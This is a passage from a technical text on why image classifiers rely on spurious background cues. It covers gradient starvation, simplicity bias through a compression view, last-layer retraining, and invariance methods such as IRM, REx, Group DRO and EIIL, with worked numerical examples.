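Both weights start at zero, so the initial rate is $2p - 1$, or 0.6 when $p = 0.8$. Early on, every image has about the same loss, so the majority contributes more to the gradient than the minority, and the background weight rises. It stops rising when the two terms in the bracket balance, at $w_{\text{sp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.69 here.

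From then on, the background weight stays fixed and only the object weight grows. Its growth keeps slowing because the factor $e^{-w_{\text{inv}}}$ shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. The background weight is about 10% of the object weight after a training time of 1,000 and about 5% after 1,000,000, so training a thousand times longer only halves the reliance on the background.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, for the wider class of tasks they consider, the background's share falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$, multiplied by a factor that grows with $p$. This background weight is harmless while the object is clear, because the object still outweighs it. It causes errors when the background cue is stronger in the test images than in training, or when the object is fainter.

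An experiment with deep networks tested for the same effect while ruling out geometric skew. It used two copies of a set of images, one with a background cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. The agreeing copy was then duplicated until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicates don't change which images are hardest, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced data were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on the balanced data, on digits and CIFAR-10 alike.

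### One learned cue can starve another

Training may also fail to develop the object feature, because an image that the network already classifies confidently has a gradient close to zero and contributes almost nothing to further learning.

In COCO-on-Colours, 640 boats appear on their assigned colour and 160 on other colours. Before training, the network gives each of the nine labels a probability of about 0.11, so each boat pushes the boat score up by 0.89, for a total of 711. Suppose the network then learns the colour and gives the 640 boats a probability of 0.99. They now contribute 6.4, while the other 160 contribute 142. The training signal for learning what boats look like has fallen to about a fifth of its initial size, and nearly all of it comes from the minority images.

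*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give it a more general definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and $z_j^*$ the fully trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

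$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making one feature stronger weakens the response to the other. They prove that this happens between two features of unequal strength that occur together in the same images. The proof covers two classes and networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their parameters, which is some distance from the networks that developers use.

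A small change in the training data can make a network ignore a cue it would otherwise use. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a small network on two classes of points in a plane. The classes overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both directions. When the researchers shifted the points just enough for a vertical line to separate the classes, the network learned that line and ignored the vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

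If confidence causes the starvation, limiting confidence should reduce it. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on the size of the network's scores. They used coloured digits sorted into two classes, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing. ERM scored 23.7% on the test images. The penalty raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

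The penalised network still used colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ERM network. But its predictions were less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present. This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the penalty as a remedy, because the researchers chose the penalty's settings using the test images.

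Pezeshki and colleagues also retell a thought experiment about a network that learns from a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once the network has learned to follow the arrows, it has no errors left to correct, so it does not learn chess. In their view, the problem is that learning stops at that point, not the arrows themselves.

### The cost of a complicated rule

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) try to predict which solution training reaches from the amount of data, whereas the mechanisms so far describe how it reaches a bad one. Their idea comes from data compression. Suppose one person has the images and their labels, another has only the images, and the first wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible. The first person can send a model that predicts the labels, followed by whatever corrections it needs.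 Encoding a label to which the model gives probability $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, so good predictions keep the corrections short.

Part of the cost of the labels is the same for every model, because it comes from real uncertainty about them. Leaving that part out, the expected total for a model $p$ and $N$ training images is

$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of excess bits per label. Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network behaves like the model with the lowest total.

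Suppose a model that reads the background takes 200 bits to describe and uses 0.30 extra bits per label, while a model that reads the object takes 3,200 bits and uses 0.05 extra bits per label. For $N$ labeled images, the totals are equal when $200 + 0.30N = 3{,}200 + 0.05N$, which gives $N = 12{,}000$. The object model uses fewer total bits only when there are more than 12,000 images.

There can also be an upper limit. Suppose the photographs come from several sources, each with its own link between backgrounds and labels. A third model could recognise the source from subtle traces in the picture and then use the background as suits that source. Suppose this model wastes nothing but takes 28,200 bits to describe.

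| Training images | Background model | Object model | Source and background model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **500** | 3,250 | 28,200 |
| 12,000 | **3,800** | **3,800** | 28,200 |
| 100,000 | 30,200 | **8,200** | 28,200 |
| 500,000 | 150,200 | **28,200** | **28,200** |
| 1,000,000 | 300,200 | 53,200 | **28,200** |

Between 12,000 and 500,000 images, the learner selects the object model. Beyond that, it switches to the third model, which is more accurate on the training sources but may fail on photographs from a new source. Below 500,000 images, simplicity bias keeps the learner from adopting this complicated but unreliable rule. More data therefore helps the learner reject simple spurious cues but can lead it to adopt complicated ones.

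The account also predicts that the lower limit rises as exceptions to the background rule become rarer. In the example, it rises from 12,000 images to 60,000 if the rule wastes only 0.10 bits per label.

To test these predictions, Marty and colleagues measured $L(p)$ for neural networks. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra bits needed to encode the labels before the networks had finished learning. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

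In two tests, neural networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. In the first, the digit always determined the label, while colour matched it about 75% of the time. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and networks trained on many relied on the digit. In the second, the digit matched the label only 85% of the time, and colour was useless by itself because its relationship to the label differed between two equally common sources of images. A pattern along the edge of each image revealed its source, but a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use this information. Networks relied most on the digit at intermediate amounts of training data, and with more data they shifted to the patterns.

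Across all the variations Marty and colleagues tested, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The prediction relies on measurements from the same kind of network rather than on first principles. But those measurements were made on one feature at a time, and they correctly predict which feature dominates when several are present. The experiments used only small networks without convolutions. Marty and colleagues also compared models that each use a separate set of features, whereas the real networks shifted gradually from one set to the other.

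That restriction matters for the datasets of Ahmed and colleagues, where a network can use the colour if it is an assigned one and the object otherwise. Suppose the colour rule takes 200 bits and a rough object model another 1,500. If the rough model wastes 0.20 bits per label, but only on the fifth of the images where the network needs it, the average waste is 0.04 bits per label. This mixture takes fewer total bits than the 3,200-bit object model at every $N$, so collecting more images of the same kind would not make a learner switch to the object model.

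### Unlearned or merely unused

A network that relies on the background may not have learned features of the object, or it may have learned them but give them little weight. The second problem is much easier to fix, because it requires changing a few weights rather than learning new features. The randomisation test of Shah and colleagues can't distinguish the two cases, because it measures only the final scores.

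Kirichenko and colleagues separate the two possibilities with a method they call deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has three steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the biased training images.
2. Freeze the feature extractor $f_\theta$ and discard the last linear layer $w$.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of held-out images in which every combination of object and background is equally common.

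The new layer can only reweight features that the network already has. If accuracy on the minority combinations rises sharply, those features must have contained information about the object in a form that a linear layer could use. The method needs images that break the correlation.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, compared with 91.4% for a method that uses the group labels of all the training images. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue was gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

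Two other observations support the view that the Waterbirds network had learned to recognise the birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues placed the test birds on a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. They also found that its scores for a full picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the scene alone. If a bird adds 2 to the correct score and a misleading scene subtracts 3, the network gives the wrong answer even though it has recognised the bird.

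In Shah and colleagues' experiment, which seems to contradict this, the digit matched the label in every training image. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with joined images, using training sets in which the digit matched the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. At 95% and 99%, a new last layer recovered the harder half of the image with nearly the best possible accuracy. At 100%, the result depended on how hard that half was.

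Kirichenko and colleagues tested what a network learns about cars and trucks when a digit above each vehicle predicts its class in 100% of training images. As a control, they trained a network on the digits alone, then gave it a new last layer to tell cars from trucks. Its worst-group accuracy was 61.4%, about the same as that of the network trained on the full images, so seeing the vehicles throughout training had apparently taught that network nothing useful about them. When easier digits replaced the vehicles, the network trained on both halves did better than the control, at about 99% against 92%.

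On coloured digits, the features get worse as exceptions become rarer. The digits fall into five classes, and the exceptions have other classes' colours. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training images in which colour matches the label | ERM | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

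A network trained without any correlation scored 94.5%, so the network trained at 95% correlation had learned nearly everything about the shapes but mostly failed to use it. At correlations of 99.5% and above, some of the information was missing or at least harder to read. The exceptions in this dataset have swapped colours, which ERM handles comparatively well, so the features may be worse when the exceptions have new colours, as in the datasets of Ahmed and colleagues.

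In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) found a larger loss of accuracy on the photographs with ten classes, each pairing one digit with one kind of photograph. A new last layer recognised the photographs with at most about 45% accuracy, compared with around 90% for a network trained on photographs alone. With light regularisation, which discourages large weights in the new layer, accuracy fell by about 8 points over the later part of training. Without regularisation, accuracy didn't fall, but the new layer needed much larger weights. The information about the photographs seems to have weakened without disappearing.

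A network can fail to learn something quite specific. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) paired two digits with four kinds of photograph. One digit always appeared with cars or cats, and the other with trucks or dogs. The label was the kind of photograph. The digit narrowed the choice to two labels, so the network needed the photograph only to tell a vehicle from an animal.

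Du then combined the digits and photographs freely. The network answered "car" or "cat" for 99.7% of the images with the first digit. When the photograph under that digit showed a dog, it almost always answered "cat". Across all images, it chose the right label 49.2% of the time but correctly told vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time. A new last layer raised accuracy to 68.1%, still far below the 87.8% of a network trained on photographs alone. The network had learned to tell vehicles from animals, which the digit didn't indicate, but had only partly learned distinctions that the digit did indicate, such as cat from dog.

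The disagreement is therefore mostly about how strong the correlation is. Networks tend to learn about the object but underuse what they learn when a few per cent of the training images break the correlation. They learn much less about the object if no images break it and the object is much harder to learn than the spurious cue. Most ordinary collections of photographs probably contain some exceptions, which favours the more optimistic view that networks do learn about the object.

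Training a new last layer doesn't remove all of a network's reliance on spurious cues. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical images and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit with shape and texture. On images in which the two conflict, an ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

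### What pretraining contributes

Most of the best results for last-layer retraining come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated their experiments without this pretraining. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Feature extractor | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, new last layer | Blond hair, ERM | Blond hair, new last layer |
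|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet, then on the task | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained on the task only | 6.9 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 85.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet only | – | 88.7 | – | 73.1 |

On Waterbirds, ImageNet features alone gave 88.7% accuracy, so the biased training images added only about 4 points. The features the network used to recognise birds came mainly from pretraining, and the high accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence of what ERM can learn from Waterbirds itself. On the hair-colour task, by contrast, the network learned most of what it needed from the biased images, probably because it had about 162,000 of them, compared with 4,795 for Waterbirds.

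The compression account fits this difference. On Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the scene has an average loss of 0.17, or about 0.24 bits per image. That comes to roughly 1,200 bits over the whole training set, so a perfect model of the birds could save at most that much. If describing how to recognise waterbirds of every species and pose takes over 1,200 bits more than describing the scene rule, a network trained from scratch should learn the scene rule, and the worst-group accuracy of 6.9% suggests that it did. Marty and colleagues point out that a pretrained network already contains part of the description of complex features, so it can switch to them with less data.

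According to Kirichenko and colleagues, a later study led by Izmailov found that standard training by empirical risk minimization (ERM) learns features about as good as those learned by methods designed to handle spurious correlations. This suggests that such methods may help mainly by changing how much weight the model gives each feature, rather than by improving the features.

Pretraining makes object features available, but a network may later stop using them. CLIP's predictions, for example, barely depended on background colour until Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on biased images. Training a new last layer for the fine-tuned model on recombined images would show whether fine-tuning had erased the object features or only made the model rely more on background colour.

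## What it means for a classifier to be invariant across groups

On the Waterbirds training images, the scene-only classifier has an average loss of 0.17, but its loss is 0.05 in the majority group and 2.43 in the minority group. A classifier that used only the bird should do about equally well in both. A developer who knows each image's group can therefore penalise differences in loss between the groups during training, as well as errors.

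Researchers have proposed several ways to compare a classifier across groups, and they aren't equivalent. Some compare the network's features, some compare the best classifier possible on those features, and some compare the loss. All of them need groups that differ in how the background relates to the label. Two random halves of a training set would show almost no difference on any of these measures, whatever the network relied on.

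### Matching features within each class

Let $f_\theta(x)$ again stand for the network's features and $e$ for a group. Matching features within each class means that, for every label $y$ and every pair of groups $e$ and $e'$,

$$P(f_\theta(x) \mid y, e) = P(f_\theta(x) \mid y, e').$$

In the Waterbirds dataset, an invariant classifier's features would need to have the same distribution for waterbirds on water as for waterbirds on land. A feature that responds to webbed feet meets this condition, unlike one that responds to blue water.

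A common measure of the mismatch is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel $k$, a function that is large when two lists of features are similar. Take images $u, u'$ of one class from the majority group and $v, v'$ of the same class from the minority group. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(f_\theta(u), f_\theta(u')) + \mathbb{E}\,k(f_\theta(v), f_\theta(v')) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(f_\theta(u), f_\theta(v)).$$

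The discrepancy between two groups is zero when images from different groups are, on average, as similar as images from the same group. With a suitable kernel, that happens only if the two groups have identical distributions. Training adds the discrepancy for each class to the ordinary loss. In preliminary experiments, Ahmed and colleagues found that comparing one class at a time worked much better than comparing all the features at once.

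Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Invariant Risk Minimization* why making the features' overall distribution the same in every group can reduce accuracy. Suppose waterbirds make up half of one group and nine-tenths of the other. If the features have the same overall distribution in both groups, the classifier must predict "waterbird" equally often in both. If it classifies every bird in the balanced group correctly, it can classify at most 60% of the other group correctly.

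Matching within classes avoids this problem but can still be too strict. If the waterbirds on water are mostly albatrosses and those on land mostly mallards, even features that describe only the bird will differ between the groups. A penalty on that difference would push the network to discard useful information about species.

A network can also meet the condition while relying on the background. Suppose a network classifies Coloured MNIST images by colour when the colour is one assigned to a digit, and by shape otherwise. If its features encode only the resulting answer, they are identical in both groups for every digit, even though this rule fails under systematic shift.

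### One best classifier for every group

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a condition on the relation between features and labels, which allows the features themselves to vary. Their approach, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features on which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible in every group. With $R_e$ for the average loss in group $e$, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ f_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ f_\theta) \;\text{ for every } e.$$

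When the loss is cross-entropy or squared error and $w$ can be any function, the constraint means that images with the same features have the same average label in every group where those features occur.

Features that describe only the scene fail this condition on the majority and minority groups of Waterbirds. Lakes always appear with waterbirds in the majority group and with landbirds in the minority group, so no single classifier that uses only the scene is best in both.

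The result depends on how the images are grouped. Suppose instead that one group contains all the land scenes and the other all the water scenes, and that 90% of the birds in each group match their scene. The best classifier that uses only the scene gives "landbird" a probability of 0.9 in the land group and "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 in the water group. One classifier can do both because no scene occurs in both groups, so a classifier that ignores the bird can satisfy the invariance condition.

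Invariance can also fail for features that describe only the bird. For example, a distant silhouette might fit waterbirds and landbirds equally well. If waterbirds make up a quarter of one group and half of another, the best probability of "waterbird" for this silhouette is 0.25 in the first and 0.5 in the second. This problem is largely absent from the Waterbirds dataset, where landbirds make up 76.8% of the majority group and 76.7% of the minority group.

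### Deriving the IRMv1 penalty

The exact problem is hard to solve because checking the constraint means finding the best classifier for every group each time the features change. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore turned the constraint into a penalty.

The distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each group is an obvious but poor measure of invariance. If the network shrinks a background feature to a hundredth of its size, the best classifier for a group can compensate by making the feature's weight a hundred times larger. The distance therefore grows as the feature shrinks and drops only when the feature disappears completely, so gradient descent would move away from the solution.

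They used the slope of the loss instead. If the loss is convex in $w$, its gradient with respect to $w$ is zero exactly when $w$ is best for that group. This still leaves a loophole, because multiplying the features by a tiny number and $w$ by its inverse shrinks the penalty without changing any prediction. To close it, Arjovsky and colleagues fixed the classifier. The whole network now produces the scores $z$, and a dummy multiplier $\mu$, which always equals 1, takes the place of the classifier. This gives the practical method, IRMv1:

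$$\min_{\theta, w} \sum_e \left[ R_e(z) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_e(\mu z)}{\partial \mu}\bigg|_{\mu = 1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training never changes $\mu$. The derivative only indicates whether larger or smaller scores would lower the loss in a group. For cross-entropy it is

$$\frac{\partial R_e(\mu z)}{\partial \mu}\bigg|_{\mu = 1} = \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\sum_k p_k z_k - z_y\Big],$$

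which is positive if the network is overconfident in that group and negative if it is too cautious.

To see why a nonzero derivative can reveal a group-dependent cue, suppose the network looks only at the scene. It scores the label that fits the scene higher than the other label by $s$, which gives that label a probability $p$. In a group where the scene matches the bird in a share $q$ of the images, the derivative is

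$$s\,(p - q).$$

If $q$ is 0.9 in one group and 0.8 in another of equal size, ERM gives $p = 0.85$, with $s = 1.73$. The derivatives are then −0.087 and +0.087. They cancel in the average that ERM minimises, but their squares add up to 0.015. Both derivatives are zero only when $s = 0$, which means the classifier ignores the scene.

A feature of the bird that is right 75% of the time in both groups causes no such conflict, because $p = 0.75$ makes both derivatives zero. But switching from the scene to the bird raises the sum of the two groups' losses from 0.85 to 1.12, so the bird classifier has a lower total than this scene classifier only if $\lambda$ is above about 19.

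### Equal loss and the least loss in the worst group

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare the losses directly. Their method, REx, has a simple version called V-REx, which penalises the variance of the losses across the $m$ groups:

$$\min_{\theta, w} \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e + \beta \operatorname{Var}(R_1, \ldots, R_m).$$

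The scene-only classifier on Waterbirds has losses of 0.05 in the majority group and 2.43 in the minority group, so the variance is 1.42. Training can reduce this variance by lowering the minority group's loss or raising the majority group's. Krueger and colleagues accept somewhat lower training accuracy to get predictions that vary less between groups.

Equal loss is a poor target when one group is harder for reasons unrelated to the background. If the minority images are blurrier, a classifier that uses only the bird will have a higher loss on them, and the penalty may make it perform just as badly on the clear images. A classifier that uses only the scene can also have equal loss across groups. In the example with one group of land scenes and one of water scenes, its loss is 0.33 in both.

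Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to Waterbirds, minimises the highest loss in any group:

$$\min_{\theta, w} \; \max_{g} \; R_g(\theta, w).$$

Minimizing the highest group loss aims at robustness, not strictly at invariance, because it doesn't require the model to behave the same way across groups. Suppose images of distant waterbirds on lakes are the hardest to classify. Giving the lake a little weight then lowers the highest loss, so the best model by this criterion uses the background.

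Minimising the highest group loss protects against any mixture of the training groups. This covers the changed proportions in the Waterbirds test set but not a boat in a canyon, which appears in none of the COCO-on-Places training groups. A second version of REx, MM-REx, goes beyond mixtures by allowing negative weights on groups. With two groups and a lowest weight of −1, it minimises twice the higher loss minus the lower one, as if the harder group could make up more than 100% of the test set.

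Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard technical conditions, a solution that minimises the highest group loss is a stationary point of some weighted average of the group losses. Group DRO therefore amounts to choosing weights for the groups, which helps only if, under some choice of weights, relying on the background does not reduce the weighted loss.

Their coloured digits, set up like those in the gradient starvation experiment, show the difference. Colour matches the label in 80% of one training group and 90% of the other, while shape matches it in about 75% of both, so colour predicts the label better than shape however the two groups are weighted. In the test images, colour usually indicates the wrong label. The table gives the accuracies that Krueger and colleagues report, in per cent.

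| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Group DRO would be more likely to do well if its groups were the four combinations of label and colour, as in Waterbirds. The invariance methods' scores are also biased upward, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 using test accuracy, and Krueger and colleagues reused those settings.

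The advantage disappeared when Krueger and colleagues ran the DomainBed test suite and used held-out images from the training groups to choose settings. On DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, ERM scored 52.0%, IRMv1 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%. On three more realistic image datasets, neither penalty beat ERM by more than 0.7 points, and both did slightly worse than ERM on one of the three.

Which penalty works better depends on how the groups differ. V-REx did better than IRMv1 on coloured digits when the groups also differed in how common certain digits or shades were. In simulated data where the amount of noise in the outcome varied, IRMv1 succeeded and REx did poorly.

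### Background cues that pass the test

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a classifier that is best in every training group stays best in all other groups, under conditions that photographs are unlikely to meet. As *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out, both the features and the classifier must be linear. The groups must also be sufficiently diverse, and there must be more than

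$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

of them, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ the number of independent features that the model keeps. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 inputs, so keeping 100 features would take more than 12,000 groups.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a simpler threshold for a model in which object and background features are normally distributed. In the linear case, IRM recovers the classifier that uses only the object when there are more groups than background features. With the same number of groups or fewer, a classifier that also uses the background can meet IRM's condition and have a lower loss.

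A classifier can be invariant across groups and still rely on the background. Suppose two background features, wetness and greenery, average 2 and 1 for waterbirds in one group and 1 and 2 in the other. The averages for landbirds are the negatives of these, and each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the two features averages 3 for waterbirds and −3 for landbirds in both groups, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both. That classifier is right 98.3% of the time, compared with 84.1% for one based on a bird feature that averages 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, with the same standard deviation of 1.

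IRM would therefore favour a classifier that uses the background. In a new group where wetness and greenery average −2 and −1 for waterbirds, the classifier based on their sum would be right 1.7% of the time. A third training group with averages of 2 and 2 would have ruled it out, because the sum would average 4 there.

For non-linear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only the object when the background resembles those in training and uses all the features otherwise. Its IRMv1 penalty is nearly zero, but on sufficiently different backgrounds it behaves like one trained with ERM. They extend their results to penalties like that of REx. The construction proves that such a classifier exists, but not that training would find it. Simplicity bias may make that less likely, because a rule with a special case for unfamiliar backgrounds is fairly complicated.

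In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found a problem specific to the dummy multiplier. Their example, restated here in terms of birds, has two binary features and a squared loss. The bird feature matches the label 90% of the time in both groups, while the scene matches it 80% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. The model outputs a number between −1 for "landbird" and 1 for "waterbird". The table shows the output when the bird feature indicates a waterbird, then the losses. In the last column, the scene matches the label 10% of the time.

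| Method | Output, scene agrees | Output, scene disagrees | Loss, 80% group | Loss, 75% group | Loss, 10% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 uses the scene more than ERM does, yet its penalty is zero. In both groups the model is overconfident when bird and scene agree and underconfident when they disagree. In the 75% group, the best outputs would be 0.93 when they agree and 0.50 when they disagree. A single multiplier changes all the outputs together, so the two errors cancel in the derivative of the loss with respect to that multiplier. Adding more groups doesn't help as long as the scene matches the label more than 72% of the time in all of them.

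The practical harm in this example is limited because all three models give the same labels. The bird feature always outweighs the scene, so the models differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM.

Their analysis also partly supports exact IRM. In examples of this kind, exact IRM can find the classifier that uses only the bird from any two different groups. This is consistent with the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues, since two groups outnumber one background feature. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) proves that, under its own conditions, a solution to the exact problem also minimises the highest loss over all groups, including those absent from training. The proof covers the exact constraint but not the gradient penalty.

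However, exact IRM is fragile with real data. In another example, Kamath and colleagues changed the match rates of three groups by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. The bird feature was then no longer equally reliable in every group, so the only remaining solution was to output zero for every image. A developer therefore needs a penalty that tolerates small differences, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

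### Networks that fit every training image

A large network can learn to classify every training image correctly and with high confidence. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, and so are the variance of the losses, the highest loss and the gradient for the dummy multiplier. With two labels, if the correct one scores 10 higher than the other, an image contributes about −0.00045 to the derivative, and the square of that is about 0.0000002. The penalties therefore do almost nothing to make the network rely on the object. On Coloured MNIST, a rule that follows assigned colours and otherwise uses the shape would pass all of these tests.

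Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that choosing a different penalty does not always solve the problem. They study linear classifiers with far more input features than training images, and two groups of images that differ in how the background is linked to the label. In some such settings, any method that classifies every training image correctly with a margin will almost certainly produce a classifier that is wrong at least half the time for some strength of that link.

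A classifier that fits every image and ignores the background exists in these settings, but the training data are not enough to reliably distinguish it from other classifiers that fit every image. Wald and colleagues also give a two-stage method that finds an almost invariant classifier from the same data without having to fit every image. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, but it suggests that preventing a perfect fit may matter as much as choosing the right penalty.

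Sagawa and colleagues tested this with Group DRO. To prevent a perfect fit, they either penalised large weights, up to 10,000 times more strongly than usual, or stopped training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent on Waterbirds and on recognising blond hair.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | Blond hair, ERM | Blond hair, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
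| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Regularisation alone made ERM worse, because a network that cannot fit every example lowers its average loss most by fitting the large groups instead of the small ones. Combined with Group DRO, regularisation by early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points on Waterbirds and 47 on hair colour, but average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.4% to 93.2%.

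Low training loss in a small group may still not carry over to new images. With the strong penalty on weights, Group DRO's accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance that depends on the number of images $n_g$ in each group:

$$\min_{\theta, w} \max_g \left\{ R_g + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

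The developer chooses the constant $C$. The allowance for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times as large as the one for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the waterbirds more weight.

Comparing groups one class at a time can also reveal differences that the average loss hides. When the groups are land scenes and water scenes, the scene-only classifier has the same average loss in both, but among landbirds alone, its loss is 0.11 on land and 2.30 on water. Ahmed and colleagues introduced class-wise versions of IRMv1, REx and Group DRO because networks may learn some classes sooner than others, and averaging over classes can obscure differences between groups. However, each class-wise comparison uses fewer images, sometimes only one or two per batch.

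The images in a small group may also represent it poorly. Group DRO treats the 56 waterbirds on land as a fair sample of all such pictures, but the test images might show other species or other kinds of forest. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, extend Group DRO to shifts inside groups. For each group, they consider every distribution $Q_g$ within a certain distance of the training distribution $P_g$, and minimise the worst loss that any of them gives:

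$$\min_{\theta, w} \; \max_g \; \sup_{Q_g:\; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \,\le\, \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q_g}[\ell].$$

A bound on $W_\infty$, a version of the Wasserstein distance, limits how far the features of any one image can move while its label stays the same. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, like the allowance of Sagawa and colleagues, so the features of images in small groups can move further than those in large ones. Reweighting, by contrast, can only change how much the existing images count.

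Jo and colleagues also built versions of standard benchmarks in which the minority images differ between training and test, sometimes only by splitting the same images differently. They report that existing methods failed on these versions while theirs still did well. This is good evidence that a small minority group can mislead Group DRO even when every group label is correct.

The extension probably protects less against systematic shift because it measures distance in the network's features. A boat in a canyon is close to a boat on a beach only if the network already gives the background little weight.

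## Inferring the groups from a model's own bias

None of these penalties works unless each training image is assigned to a group, and most photo datasets don't include these assignments. A developer could label the backgrounds by hand, but would first have to guess which cue the network will rely on. Creager and colleagues avoid both problems by starting with a network that is already biased. A network that relies on the background does well on images where the background and label agree and badly on images where they disagree, so its predictions can be used to separate the two groups.

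Their method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), has three steps:

1. Train a network by ERM. This is the reference model.
2. Freeze the reference model and divide the training images into two groups so that its IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new network from scratch with those groups, using IRM, Group DRO or another method that takes groups.

The second step keeps the network fixed and changes the groups to raise the IRMv1 penalty, whereas IRMv1 normally trains the network to lower that penalty on fixed groups.

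With two labels, let $y_i$ be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. Let $z_i$ be the reference model's score for image $i$, which is positive when the model favours "waterbird", and $\hat y_i$ the probability of "waterbird" that follows from it. The image then adds

$$d_i = (\hat y_i - y_i)\, z_i$$

to the derivative that IRMv1 penalises. Each image also has a number $q_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability that it belongs to the first group. The search looks for the values of $q_i$ that maximise

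$$\left(\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sum_i q_i}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sum_i (1-q_i)\, d_i}{\sum_i (1-q_i)}\right)^2,$$

the sum of the two groups' squared average derivatives.

### A worked example

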